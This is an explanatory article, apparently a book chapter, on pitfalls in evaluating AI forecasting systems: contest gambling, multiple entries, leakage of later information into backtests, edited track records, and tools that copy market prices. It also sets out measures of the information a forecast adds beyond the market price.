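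This flaw matters for comparisons with AI because Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the site's top 2%. The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the problem and that its superforecasters' own platform uses a proper scoring rule. The original tournament had the same flaw, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt that it decided the result. They estimate that exploiting it could give an advantage of 10 to 20%, while Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters beat the other research teams by 35 to 72%.

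### Paying by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts buy a better chance. For a single question with n forecasters,

Chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Forecasters can change only their own score in this formula, and the scoring rule is proper, so they maximise their chance of winning by reporting their true beliefs. With several questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's chance of winning across the questions and then draws one winner.

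In the election example with one gambler and one honest forecaster, the gambler's chance of finishing first is 58% if the chosen candidate wins and 26% if the candidate loses, or 42% on average. The honest forecaster's chance is 58%, so gambling no longer improves the chance of finishing first.

The drawback is that the winner is nearly random. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even someone who foresaw everything would win a contest of 100 people at most 2% of the time. In a contest of 20 forecasters, one with a Brier score of 0.10 would win 5.1% of the time if the other 19 scored 0.12, compared with 5% if the winner were picked at random. Such a small reward for accuracy also gives forecasters little reason to work hard. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest with one question and two forecasters can do better at picking the more accurate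 forecaster.

A second version holds a separate lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the questions as independent, which they would not do in the election example. With 20 forecasters and 10,000 questions that all depend on one election, the gambler would again win nearly half the time.

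Neither lottery removes the incentive to gamble if the organiser also publishes the raw scores. An AI company that wants to advertise the top score will still gain by gambling for it, even if another entrant gets the prize money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but companies that enter for publicity would then probably stay away.

### The best of many entries

Even if everyone forecasts honestly, the top score in a large field usually overstates the winner's skill. With about 225 independent questions, an entry's average Brier score has a standard error of 0.01 under the assumptions used earlier. If 20 equally good entries have independent errors of that size, the top scorer will on average look 0.019 better than it is. That is more than the 0.017 by which superforecasters led the best AI systems in early 2026. The expected overstatement is 0.012 with five entries, 0.025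 with 100 and 0.030 with 500. It is smaller if the entries are similar, because they then tend to be lucky on the same questions.

When entrants differ in skill, the winner is probably both good and lucky. Winners' results in later contests can help separate skill from luck. In Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), five of the 15 top scorers from the 2022 contest entered again. On average they came 395th, better than 88% of about 3,300 entrants. The post concludes that most winners were well above average but needed luck to reach the top. The sample is small and includes only people who chose to return. Ezra Karger of FRI did repeat a top result. He came seventh in 2022 and outscored all but four of more than 4,200 entries the next year, though this time he could consult other people's forecasts first.

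AI systems also drop in the rankings from one season to the next. Preseen placed third in one Metaculus Cup season, but partway through the next, Astral Codex Ten found the company's bot in 40th place.

A developer who controls several entries can benefit from luck more systematically. In the election example, if two bots back opposite candidates, one of them is guaranteed to score about 0.09. The developer can then advertise that bot and drop the other. If three unrelated events each decide a third of the questions, eight bots cover every combination of outcomes.

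Multiple entries have also been a problem on leaderboards outside forecasting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let companies test several private variants at once without having to release them or reveal who made them. The paper counted 43 private variants from Meta, 16 of them on a separate leaderboard for images. If the other 27 had been equally good, with independent errors, the top scorer would have looked about two standard errors better than it was. Such testing also has a real benefit, because variants differ in quality and the company can release a better one. The more new votes the chosen model collects after its release, the less luck affects its published score.

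Forecasting leaderboards can be gamed in similar ways. ForecastBench lists some entries anonymously, so a developer could claim an entry that did well and stay silent about one that did badly. Developers can also choose which contests to mention. Where a leaderboard uses relative scores such as the peer score, a developer could enter deliberately bad bots to raise its other bots' scores. If ten rivals each gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, adding five bots that gave it 10% would raise the peer score of an 80% forecast from 29 to 88. The rivals on that question would gain too, so this improves a bot's rank only if its strongest rivals skip the question.

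### Turning $35 into $1.94 million

Trading profits attract attention and raise the same problem as first places do. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. That is a 55,000-fold gain, equal to nearly 16 doublings in a row.

A trader who knows no more than the market has at most one chance in about 55,000 of making such a gain at fair prices, whatever the betting strategy. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if only a few hundred people tried. But if a million traders had repeatedly staked everything they had, up to 18 could have got that far by luck alone. Journalists seldom hear from people who lost $35, so the number of failed attempts is unknown.

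A gain made from thousands of small, unrelated bets would be strong evidence of skill, much stronger than the same gain made from 16 all-or-nothing bets. The trader would need to disclose every bet and deposit, and every other account that he or his company had run. Comparable results from other AI traders, including those who lost everything and quit, would show how unusual his success was.

If the profit did come from skill, that skill may not have been mainly in estimating probabilities. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems profit partly because they can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts. The trader said he couldn't repeat his result, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. His profit is evidence that his system found many wrong prices on Kalshi during those months, but it is only weak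 evidence of how well the system answers questions that nobody trades on.

FutureSearch's result is less dramatic but easier to interpret, because the company started with a large sum and uses its AI to bet wherever it thinks the market is wrong. Its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Luck could easily account for that gain. If the company had split the money evenly across 100 independent bets at even odds, chance alone would give the return a standard deviation of 10%.

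### Repairs

Testing forecasters over several separate periods is the best defence against gambling. If each period has its own even-odds election, the gambler must guess all three winners to lead the honest forecaster over three periods, which happens one time in eight. Over ten periods the gambler needs at least eight correct guesses, which happens about 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues also recommend reporting how much a forecaster's results vary as well as their average, as is common in finance. This makes it easy to recognise a gambler who scores 0.09 in one period and 0.73 in the next.

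Organisers can limit each developer to one entry, or make developers name their main entry before the first question opens. They can also publish the scores of all entries, including those that developers withdraw. Hiding the standings until the end would make it harder for contestants to know when they need to gamble. The Metaculus Cup shows its standings during the season.

A confidence interval for the winner has to allow for the number of entries. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. With a standard error of 0.01, a single entry needs to beat a fixed benchmark by 0.020 to be significant at the 95% level. The best of 20 needs a lead of 0.030, and the best of 500 needs 0.039. If all 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus compared with the market price were exactly as accurate as the price, about 13 would appear significantly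 better without a correction.

The correction is practical if the organiser can add questions. Detecting the same lead takes about 2.4 times as many questions with 20 entries as with one, and about four times as many with 500. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the number of questions a contest needs to reliably pick a nearly best forecaster must grow with the logarithm of the number of entrants.

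Organisers can avoid the correction by choosing the winner on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another, as Metaculus does with its bot team. The best of 20 entries then needs only the ordinary lead of 0.020 on the new questions, because its luck on the old ones doesn't affect its new score.

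## Backtests and records reported after the fact

A developer who changes a system may wait months for a live contest to show whether the change helped. A backtest shows this the same day, but it is fair only if the system uses no information from after the chosen forecast date. In practice, later information often leaks in. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a system reads during the test from information that its base model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues describe a further leak, in which the choice of questions reveals the answers.

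### How later knowledge gets in

Suppose a developer running a backtest in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could have resolved only as No. A system that can tell when the test is taking place can answer correctly without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and it could have resolved by January 2024 only as Yes. In another dataset, the share was at least 10%. If a system scored 0 instead of 0.18 on 3.8% of its questions, its average Brier score would improve by 0.007. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date, but this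 leaves them with fewer questions.

Questions written afterwards also leave out some that a forecaster could reasonably have faced in advance. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters stop writing about it, and a program that turns news articles into questions is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue later that year, though a forecaster in 2024 might have been asked about it.

The second leak comes from web searches. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but the dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, limiting results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles often appear next to new headlines or comments. *AIA Forecaster* describes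 a search for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, that returned the price on 23 July 2025 from a live price display.

Correctly dated pages can also leak later information, because today's search engines use newer data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, a prominent result was an article about the Electoral College. Few people connected that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A forecaster can infer from such results what will matter later, and a filter that removes articles mentioning later events can't catch them. A simple search that only matches words would avoid the problem, but its results would be less useful.

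The last leak is through the base model's training data. Developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They don't count this as confirmed leakage, because in October the press had already discussed a November visit, and the model could have guessed the day. They consider a model's release date the only strict limit on how recent its training data can be, although a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough in practice.

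### How much leakage inflates a score

The usual check for leakage through training compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model does better on the older ones, evaluators suspect it memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so the models should not have seen the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd forecast.

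Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the two, no matter how many questions a backtest contains. Similar accuracy before and after the cutoff therefore doesn't show that a backtest is free of leakage, either.

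Researchers measured the effect of leakage directly by training two copies of the same base model on the same filler text and on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. They included the outcomes in one copy's documents and removed them from the other's. Both copies therefore gained the same recent background knowledge, but only one could memorise answers. One document stating the outcome improved the average Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. For comparison, superforecasters led the best AI systems on ForecastBench by 0.017 in early 2026.

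A simple model explains why a little leakage goes a long way. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the distance from the honest probability to the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, and the Brier score squares it, so

Inflation = honest Brier score × (1 − (1 − w)²)

Suppose a forecast made without leaked information gave 20% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.64. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, achieving three-quarters of the possible improvement. If the original forecast was 90%, moving halfway improves the score by only 0.0075. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes, where a good forecast looks most impressive. In the experiment with 64 documents, the inflation rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overstated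 the effect on the hardest questions because the model moved less towards those outcomes.

For commercial models, Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because memorised outcomes stop there, while the advantage of recent knowledge should fade gradually. They found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 (interval 0.057 to 0.124) when they compared its backtest with forecasts that other OpenAI models had made in real time. This figure can't simply be subtracted from GPT-5.5's scores to correct them, because it relies on just 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same kind of measurement gave about twice the true average inflation in the experiment with planted leakage. A second comparison, using other companies' models, gave a drop of 0.034 that was not statistically significant.

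They found no significant leakage in several other leading models, but their tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. Leakage several times smaller could still change which model ranks first on a leaderboard.

Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models without web search on questions from the play-money site Manifold. Large commercial models appeared to lead small ones by 35.8%, but the lead fell to 8.9% on 94 questions that had resolved after every model's cutoff. Some of the fall may reflect the commercial models' knowledge of more recent news, since most of them had later cutoffs. The cutoffs are also uncertain. Douven lists September 2024 for GPT-5.4, while Zhang and Stadie list August 2025.

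### Asking a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested instructions telling models to ignore everything they had learned after the forecast date. It found that, with or without step-by-step reasoning, models kept an advantage on questions from before their cutoffs. They kept it even when their written reasoning mentioned nothing later than the permitted date, so reading the reasoning is not an adequate check. The paper rules out question difficulty as the cause and recommends using only questions from after the cutoff.

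Asking a model which outcomes it already knows doesn't work either. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the right figure, 55.51, from four options. It had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, but the paper found that across many facts, the strongest models' denials were not a reliable sign that they didn't know the outcome. A developer who removes only the questions whose answers a model claims to know will therefore leave some leakage behind.

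### The superhuman claim of 2024

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, announced a forecasting system called FiveThirtyNine, built on GPT-4o. According to the center's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, the system was right on 87.7% of 177 past events, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question. The accompanying technical report by Phan and colleagues was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

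The Brier scores supported the title no better:

| Forecaster | Brier score on 177 questions |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine before recalibration | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd, not recalibrated | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine after recalibration | 0.0934 |

The crowd was ahead until Phan and colleagues recalibrated their own system's probabilities. They did not recalibrate the crowd's, so nobody could tell whether the system forecast better or had only received a correction that would have helped the crowd as well. The sample was also far too small to confirm the system's final lead of 0.0018. Under the assumptions used earlier, the difference between two forecasters' average scores over 177 questions has a standard error of about 0.011, and confirming that lead would take about 27,000 independent questions.

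Danny Halawi, who had led the work on a rival system, then ran FiveThirtyNine's published code on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. *AI forecasting bots incoming* quotes his results. The system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, a gap of more than six standard errors on the same assumptions. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the House of Representatives in late October 2023, and one of the Metaculus questions was about this. Phan and colleagues had assumed an October 2023 cutoff, but without the day, it's unclear whether Johnson's election came before or after it.

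Halawi's check was informal, and his questions were harder, judging by the crowd's score. His check is good evidence that the original result did not generalise, but it doesn't show how much of the original score came from leakage. By then the claim had spread widely. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique from the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that a social media thread about the claim had more than half a million views within two days. FutureSearch builds competing systems, but the weaknesses in the comparison are clear from the published numbers.

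### A backtest that measured its own leaks

A year later, a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater made a much more careful attempt. In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the group's system and 0.111 for superforecasters. Here too, the system led only after recalibration. But the group also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, and its system stayed ahead even with the correction that helped them most. The lead was small enough that luck could explain it (p = 0.15).

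The group used a language model to look for leaks in 4,411 search results and then checked some of its classifications by hand. The group found 16 real leaks among 81 flagged results and 9 among 421 unflagged ones. From this, it estimated that 1.65% of all search results leaked.

That estimate may be too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of all results, so the sample underweights leaks that the language model missed. If the 421 unflagged results in the sample were typical, about 2% of the other 4,175 leaked, and the overall leak rate was about 3%.

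The group also tested how much the leaks mattered. Removing every flagged forecast worsened the system's score, measured before the final corrections, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Entering 50% for every question with at least five flags worsened it to 0.1166. These changes are small next to the lead of 0.0034, so obvious leaks are unlikely to have produced the result. But neither check can remove leaks that the language model missed, and a slanted search ranking would be especially hard to spot because no single page would look like a leak.

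The report also gives an example of leakage. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b appeared to beat all the other base models on a set of prediction-market questions, scoring 0.108 against 0.120 for the runner-up (lower is better). However, 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the answers, affecting 57% of the questions. A developer who chose the base model with the best backtest would have picked gpt-oss-120b because it found leaked answers.

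The group used OpenAI's o3 for its main results. The report gives the model's cutoff as 31 May 2024 in one passage and October 2023 in another, both before the test questions. But OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after many of the questions had resolved, so the backtest doesn't meet the strict standard of using only questions from after a model's release.

A live test avoids all these doubts, and the group ran one in August 2025. It collected forecasts on open prediction markets over seven nights and scored them on the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August. The system scored 0.100 and the market price 0.111. With so few questions, a gap of this size could easily be luck, and confirming it would take about 700. The live test also compared the system with market prices, so it does not directly test the backtest's claim about superforecasters. It does show that the system could produce respectable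 forecasts on very short-term questions with no possible leakage.

### Frozen archives

Developers can close the search leak by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses one made up of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026, each with an exact creation time. The database returns only documents from before each question's forecast date, whatever the system searches for. Ye and colleagues then replayed 216 resolved Polymarket markets and compared each forecast with the outcome and the market price at the time.

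Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models. The largest relative improvement was for Qwen3-32B, whose score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. But Ye and colleagues chose the markets in a way that favoured this result. They used a language model with access to the outcomes to search the archive, and kept only markets where it found strong evidence for what happened. Real forecasters don't know in advance which questions have evidence pointing in the right direction. The model used to select the markets was also Qwen3-32B, so the selection may have favoured evidence that this model weighs heavily.

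The archive ranks posts with a language model from 2025, so later knowledge could still influence which posts from 2024 come first in a search. The archive also doesn't address what the forecasting models learned in training, so Ye and colleagues use only models that are older than the test questions.

Combining a frozen archive with questions from after the model's release would close both main leaks. But developers most want to test a new model on the day it comes out, when no such questions exist yet. Researchers can also train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, but Zhang and Stadie note that a model with a cutoff early enough to avoid leaks on every question would be too outdated to stand in for the one under test.

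### What a developer can leave out

A record of live forecasts can mislead just as badly if the developer chooses which ones to show after the outcomes are known. Suppose a tool gives 80% to each of 100 events and only 60 happen. Its Brier score is 0.28, worse than saying 50% every time. If the developer deletes 20 of the 40 failures, the score improves to 0.19. The published record would also look well calibrated, because 75% of the remaining events happened, close to the forecast 80%.

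Choosing a record's start date after seeing the results is harder to detect, because every published forecast can be real. Suppose a tool trails the market price by 0.02 in each of the first two quarters of a year and leads it by 0.02 in each of the last two. It has no advantage over the whole year, but a record that starts in July shows a lead larger than the superforecasters' lead over AI systems in early 2026. The developer may have a good reason to start in July, such as the release of a new version. Readers can trust that reason more if the developer announced the start date before the results came in. Picking the best of many possible start dates afterwards inflates the score, much as picking the best of many entries does.

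A developer can also improve a record by editing old forecasts. Changing an 80% forecast to 30% after the event fails to happen improves that forecast's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.09. Three such edits in a record of 100 questions improve the average by 0.0165. Readers can't rule out such edits if the only copy of the record is on the developer's own website.

### Fixing a forecast in advance

A developer can prove that a forecast hasn't changed without revealing it early, which is useful for a company that trades on its forecasts or doesn't want rivals to copy them. To do this, the developer uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function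 such as SHA-256.

1. The developer writes a file with the question, the resolution criteria, the probability, the tool's version and a long random string. Without the random string, anyone could try every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one produced the hash.
2. Before the outcome is known, the developer publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow later changes.
3. After the question resolves, the developer publishes the file.
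4. Anyone can compute the file's hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the forecast existed on the recorded date and nobody has altered it since.

Publishing a file's hash proves nothing about forecasts that the developer keeps hidden. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A developer could write a file for each set, with every probability at 0% or 100%, and publish all 1,024 hashes from various accounts. One file is certain to be perfect. The developer could then reveal only that file, and its hash would be valid proof that it existed before the first question resolved.

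One fix is to require developers to open every file they have committed to, and to score each unopened forecast as 1, the worst possible Brier score. Entering 50% for missing forecasts, as ForecastBench does, would be too lenient, because a developer who has seen the outcome could hide a forecast that scored 0.64 and receive the 0.25 that a 50% forecast earns. The 50% rule works when forecasters skip questions before they know the answers.

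The rule works only if readers know about every commitment, so a third party has to keep the log. It can number the entries, accept one per developer for each question, and check that the same developer isn't using several names. It can also include the hash of the previous entry in each new one to show that it has not removed anything. Deleting an old entry would then change all the later hashes, and anyone who had saved a recent hash would notice.

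When secrecy doesn't matter, developers can send their forecasts to an independent platform that stores them with a date, as entrants to ForecastBench do. Researchers can also use the stored forecasts later. Zhang and Stadie could compare GPT-5.5's backtest with real-time forecasts by other OpenAI models only because ForecastBench had kept those forecasts.

Before running a backtest, a developer can commit to the code, the list of questions and the scoring method, which makes it harder to try many versions and report the best. The commitment doesn't make the backtest a live test, because the outcomes are already public. Nor can anyone outside the company tell whether it ran the same backtest privately before committing. To prevent that, an independent evaluator would have to choose the questions and keep them secret until the developer has handed over the finished system.

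## Copying the crowd and measuring what a tool adds to the market price

Even when a track record is live and nobody has edited it, a tool can score well by copying other people's forecasts. Prediction markets publish their prices, and a tool that repeats the price scores almost as well as the market. ForecastBench makes this easy because it supplies a price with each market question, though that price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, compared that price with the one on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084, and the newer one had 0.077.

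In August 2026, a program that repeated the market price given in its prompt would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. Dominus proposes drawing this "copier line" on the leaderboard as a zero point, because an entry at that level has added nothing to the information it received. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the line, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 above.

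A program that looked up the market price on the due date would have scored 72.3, and only 34 entries did better. Dominus thinks a tool that only copies prices couldn't reach this higher score, since ForecastBench doesn't supply the due-date price. But Bastani and colleagues point out that a tool could check the current price when it submits its forecast.

### How to recognise copying

In 2025, GPT-4.5 led all other language models on ForecastBench's market questions, including several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Its forecast matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

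A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices near 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will mostly agree with the market on those. Suppose two forecasters both say 2% on a quarter of the questions and 98% on another quarter. On the rest, each says 30% or 70%, and their answers are unrelated. Across all the questions, their forecasts still have a correlation of 0.85.

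*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate language models agree more closely with pooled human forecasts. One would expect this if both are getting closer to the truth. A new model's higher correlation with the market could therefore come from better reasoning, copying, or both.

The exact matches are better evidence that GPT-4.5 copied, because a forecaster working independently would be unlikely to match the market's number exactly on a fifth of the questions. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry in the top 30 were within half a percentage point of the market's number. Some of these near matches could have been reached without copying, on questions that were almost settled.

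A more direct test is to run the same model with and without the market price, as ForecastBench does with its own base models. Dominus reports that their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. The models would have scored even higher by repeating the price unchanged.

*AIA Forecaster* describes a similar experiment on 76 ForecastBench market questions, with different results:

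| Forecaster | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| System with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |

The model without search did worse than the market price it was given. The system with search beat the market price even when it wasn't given that price, so copying can't explain its whole score. However, the sample is small, and this was a backtest.

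An evaluator could also put a false price in the prompt. If the market stands at 60% and the prompt lists 40%, a tool that only copies the price will forecast 20 points below the market. This test works only if the tool can't find the real price. In the experiment above, the developers blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but news articles can also quote market odds.

### The Federal Reserve test

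A tool with web access may rely on market prices that weren't in its prompt. In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper ran the system on past decisions from November 2024 onwards and took precautions against leakage. The AI system did as well as the market but no better.

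The system's written explanations suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it said its starting estimate came from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from the prices of interest rate futures. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong. The explanations fit the scores, though written explanations don't always reveal what determined a model's answer.

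Good Judgment contrasts this with its own superforecasters, who gave a rate cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. If the market's probability was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that decision was better by 0.006. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, their score would have been worse by 0.15, so one success of this kind is little evidence that their certainty was justified.

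The superforecasters have a longer record. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times comparison in which they were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so that is about 16 decisions, compared with at most about 14 in the AI test. Both samples are too small to show whether anyone reliably beats the market, and Good Judgment chose which results to publicise.

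### Four measures of what a tool adds

To measure what a tool adds, an evaluator needs the market price q at the time of the forecast, the tool's forecast f, and the outcome y, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The simplest measure is the score difference:

Score difference = average of [(q − y)² − (f − y)²]

It is positive if the tool has a better Brier score than the price, and zero for an exact copier.

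A tool that loses to the price may still know something the market doesn't. Regression can detect this by using the price and the forecast together to predict the outcomes. In the version that the *AIA Forecaster* group used, the evaluator looks for the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gives this mixture the best Brier score:

Combined forecast = (1 − w)q + wf

A weight of 0 means that a user who has the price should ignore the tool, and a weight of 1 means the reverse. A weight of one-third means that when the two disagree, the outcomes justify moving the price a third of the way towards the tool's forecast. Another version gives the price and the forecast separate coefficients:

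Log odds of Yes = a + b × (log odds of q) + c × (log odds of f)

If c is reliably above zero, the forecast contains information that the price lacks.

The gain in log-likelihood measures how much that information improves the prediction. The evaluator fits one regression using the price alone and another using the price and the forecast, then compares the probabilities that each gave to what happened:

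Information added = average of [ln(probability from price and forecast) − ln(probability from price alone)]

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. A gain of one nat means giving the actual outcome 2.72 times as much probability, and a gain of 0.01 nats means giving it about 1.01 times as much.

Trading profit is the fourth measure. A trader who follows the tool buys a Yes contract if f is above q and a No contract if f is below q. If each contract pays one dollar, then

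Profit on Yes = y − q − fees

Profit on No = q − y − fees

### A worked example

Suppose every question has a price of 60%, and a tool has a signal that justifies moving to 70% half the time and to 50% the other half. When the true chance is 70%, the tool's expected gain is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 nats

When the true chance is 50%, the gain is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats

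The average is 0.021 nats per question. The table compares this tool with three others facing the same prices:

| Tool | Its forecasts | Score difference | Weight w | Information added | Expected profit per contract before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 60% | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No trades |
| Uses the signal correctly | 70% or 50% | +0.01 | 1 | 0.021 nats | 10 cents |
| Overreacts to the signal | 90% or 30% | −0.03 | 1/3 | 0.021 nats | 10 cents |
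| Guesses | 70% or 50% at random | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overreacting tool has a worse Brier score than the guesser, but it is far more useful to someone who also has the market price. That user can cut each difference between the tool's forecast and the price to a third of its size and recover the full signal. A leaderboard that shows only Brier scores would rank the guesser higher, which is the wrong order for this user.

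Overconfidence can show up in trading results when the tool's probabilities set the size of the bets, but not in profit per contract, which depends only on whether the tool is above or below the price. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's money if the probabilities are right, a trader who believes 70% when the price is 60% stakes a quarter of the money on Yes. The average growth rate then equals the tool's lead over the price in log score. A trader who follows this rule with the correct tool gains about 2.1% per question and typically doubles the money after 33 questions, while a trader using the overreacting tool loses about 10% per question.

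A profit is good evidence that a tool adds information to the market price, because a tool that only copies the price can't earn one. But profit also depends on fees, on how many contracts are for sale at the quoted price, and on which markets the trader chooses. Prophet Arena reports the economic value of forecasts alongside their accuracy and calibration, so readers can see when a tool does well on one measure and badly on another.

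All four measures need a lot of data. For a well-calibrated tool that makes small adjustments to the price, the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain is roughly 16 divided by the gain in nats. The tool in the example would need about 750 questions. One that added 0.001 nats would need about 16,000.

### Where each measure fails

If everyone has answered the same questions, ranking forecasters by the score difference gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, because the price's score is the same for every forecaster. A leaderboard based on the difference therefore separates copiers from independent forecasters no better than one based on the Brier score.

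*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, an unreviewed June 2026 preprint by a forecasting developer, gives an example of how ranking models by their lead over the market can reward copying the price. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations (combinations of a model, a prompt and the information supplied). The configuration that came closest was a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 had received the price.

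Regression coefficients become unstable when the forecast is nearly identical to the price, because the data can't separate their contributions. The preprint tested this by randomly splitting the questions into halves and ranking the configurations on each half. Across 25 rounds, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87 for Brier scores but only 0.22 for the coefficient c.

The gain in log-likelihood isn't affected by this similarity, but it was even worse for ranking individual configurations, with a correlation of 0.09. It is also biased upwards, because adding an input to a regression never worsens its fit to the data it was fitted to, even if the input is noise. For a useless forecast tested on N questions, the expected false gain is about 1/(2N) nats, or 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. An evaluator has to subtract this bias or measure the gain on new questions.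 The preprint therefore uses this measure only for whole groups of forecasters.

### How much AI forecasts add

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. The test uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price entrants had received, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the received price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would do about 0.008 worse than the newer price on average, so 442 probably overstates how many entries did worse than the price they received.

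Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the market price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who earned their title before they saw any of these questions, but less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on largely the same questions.

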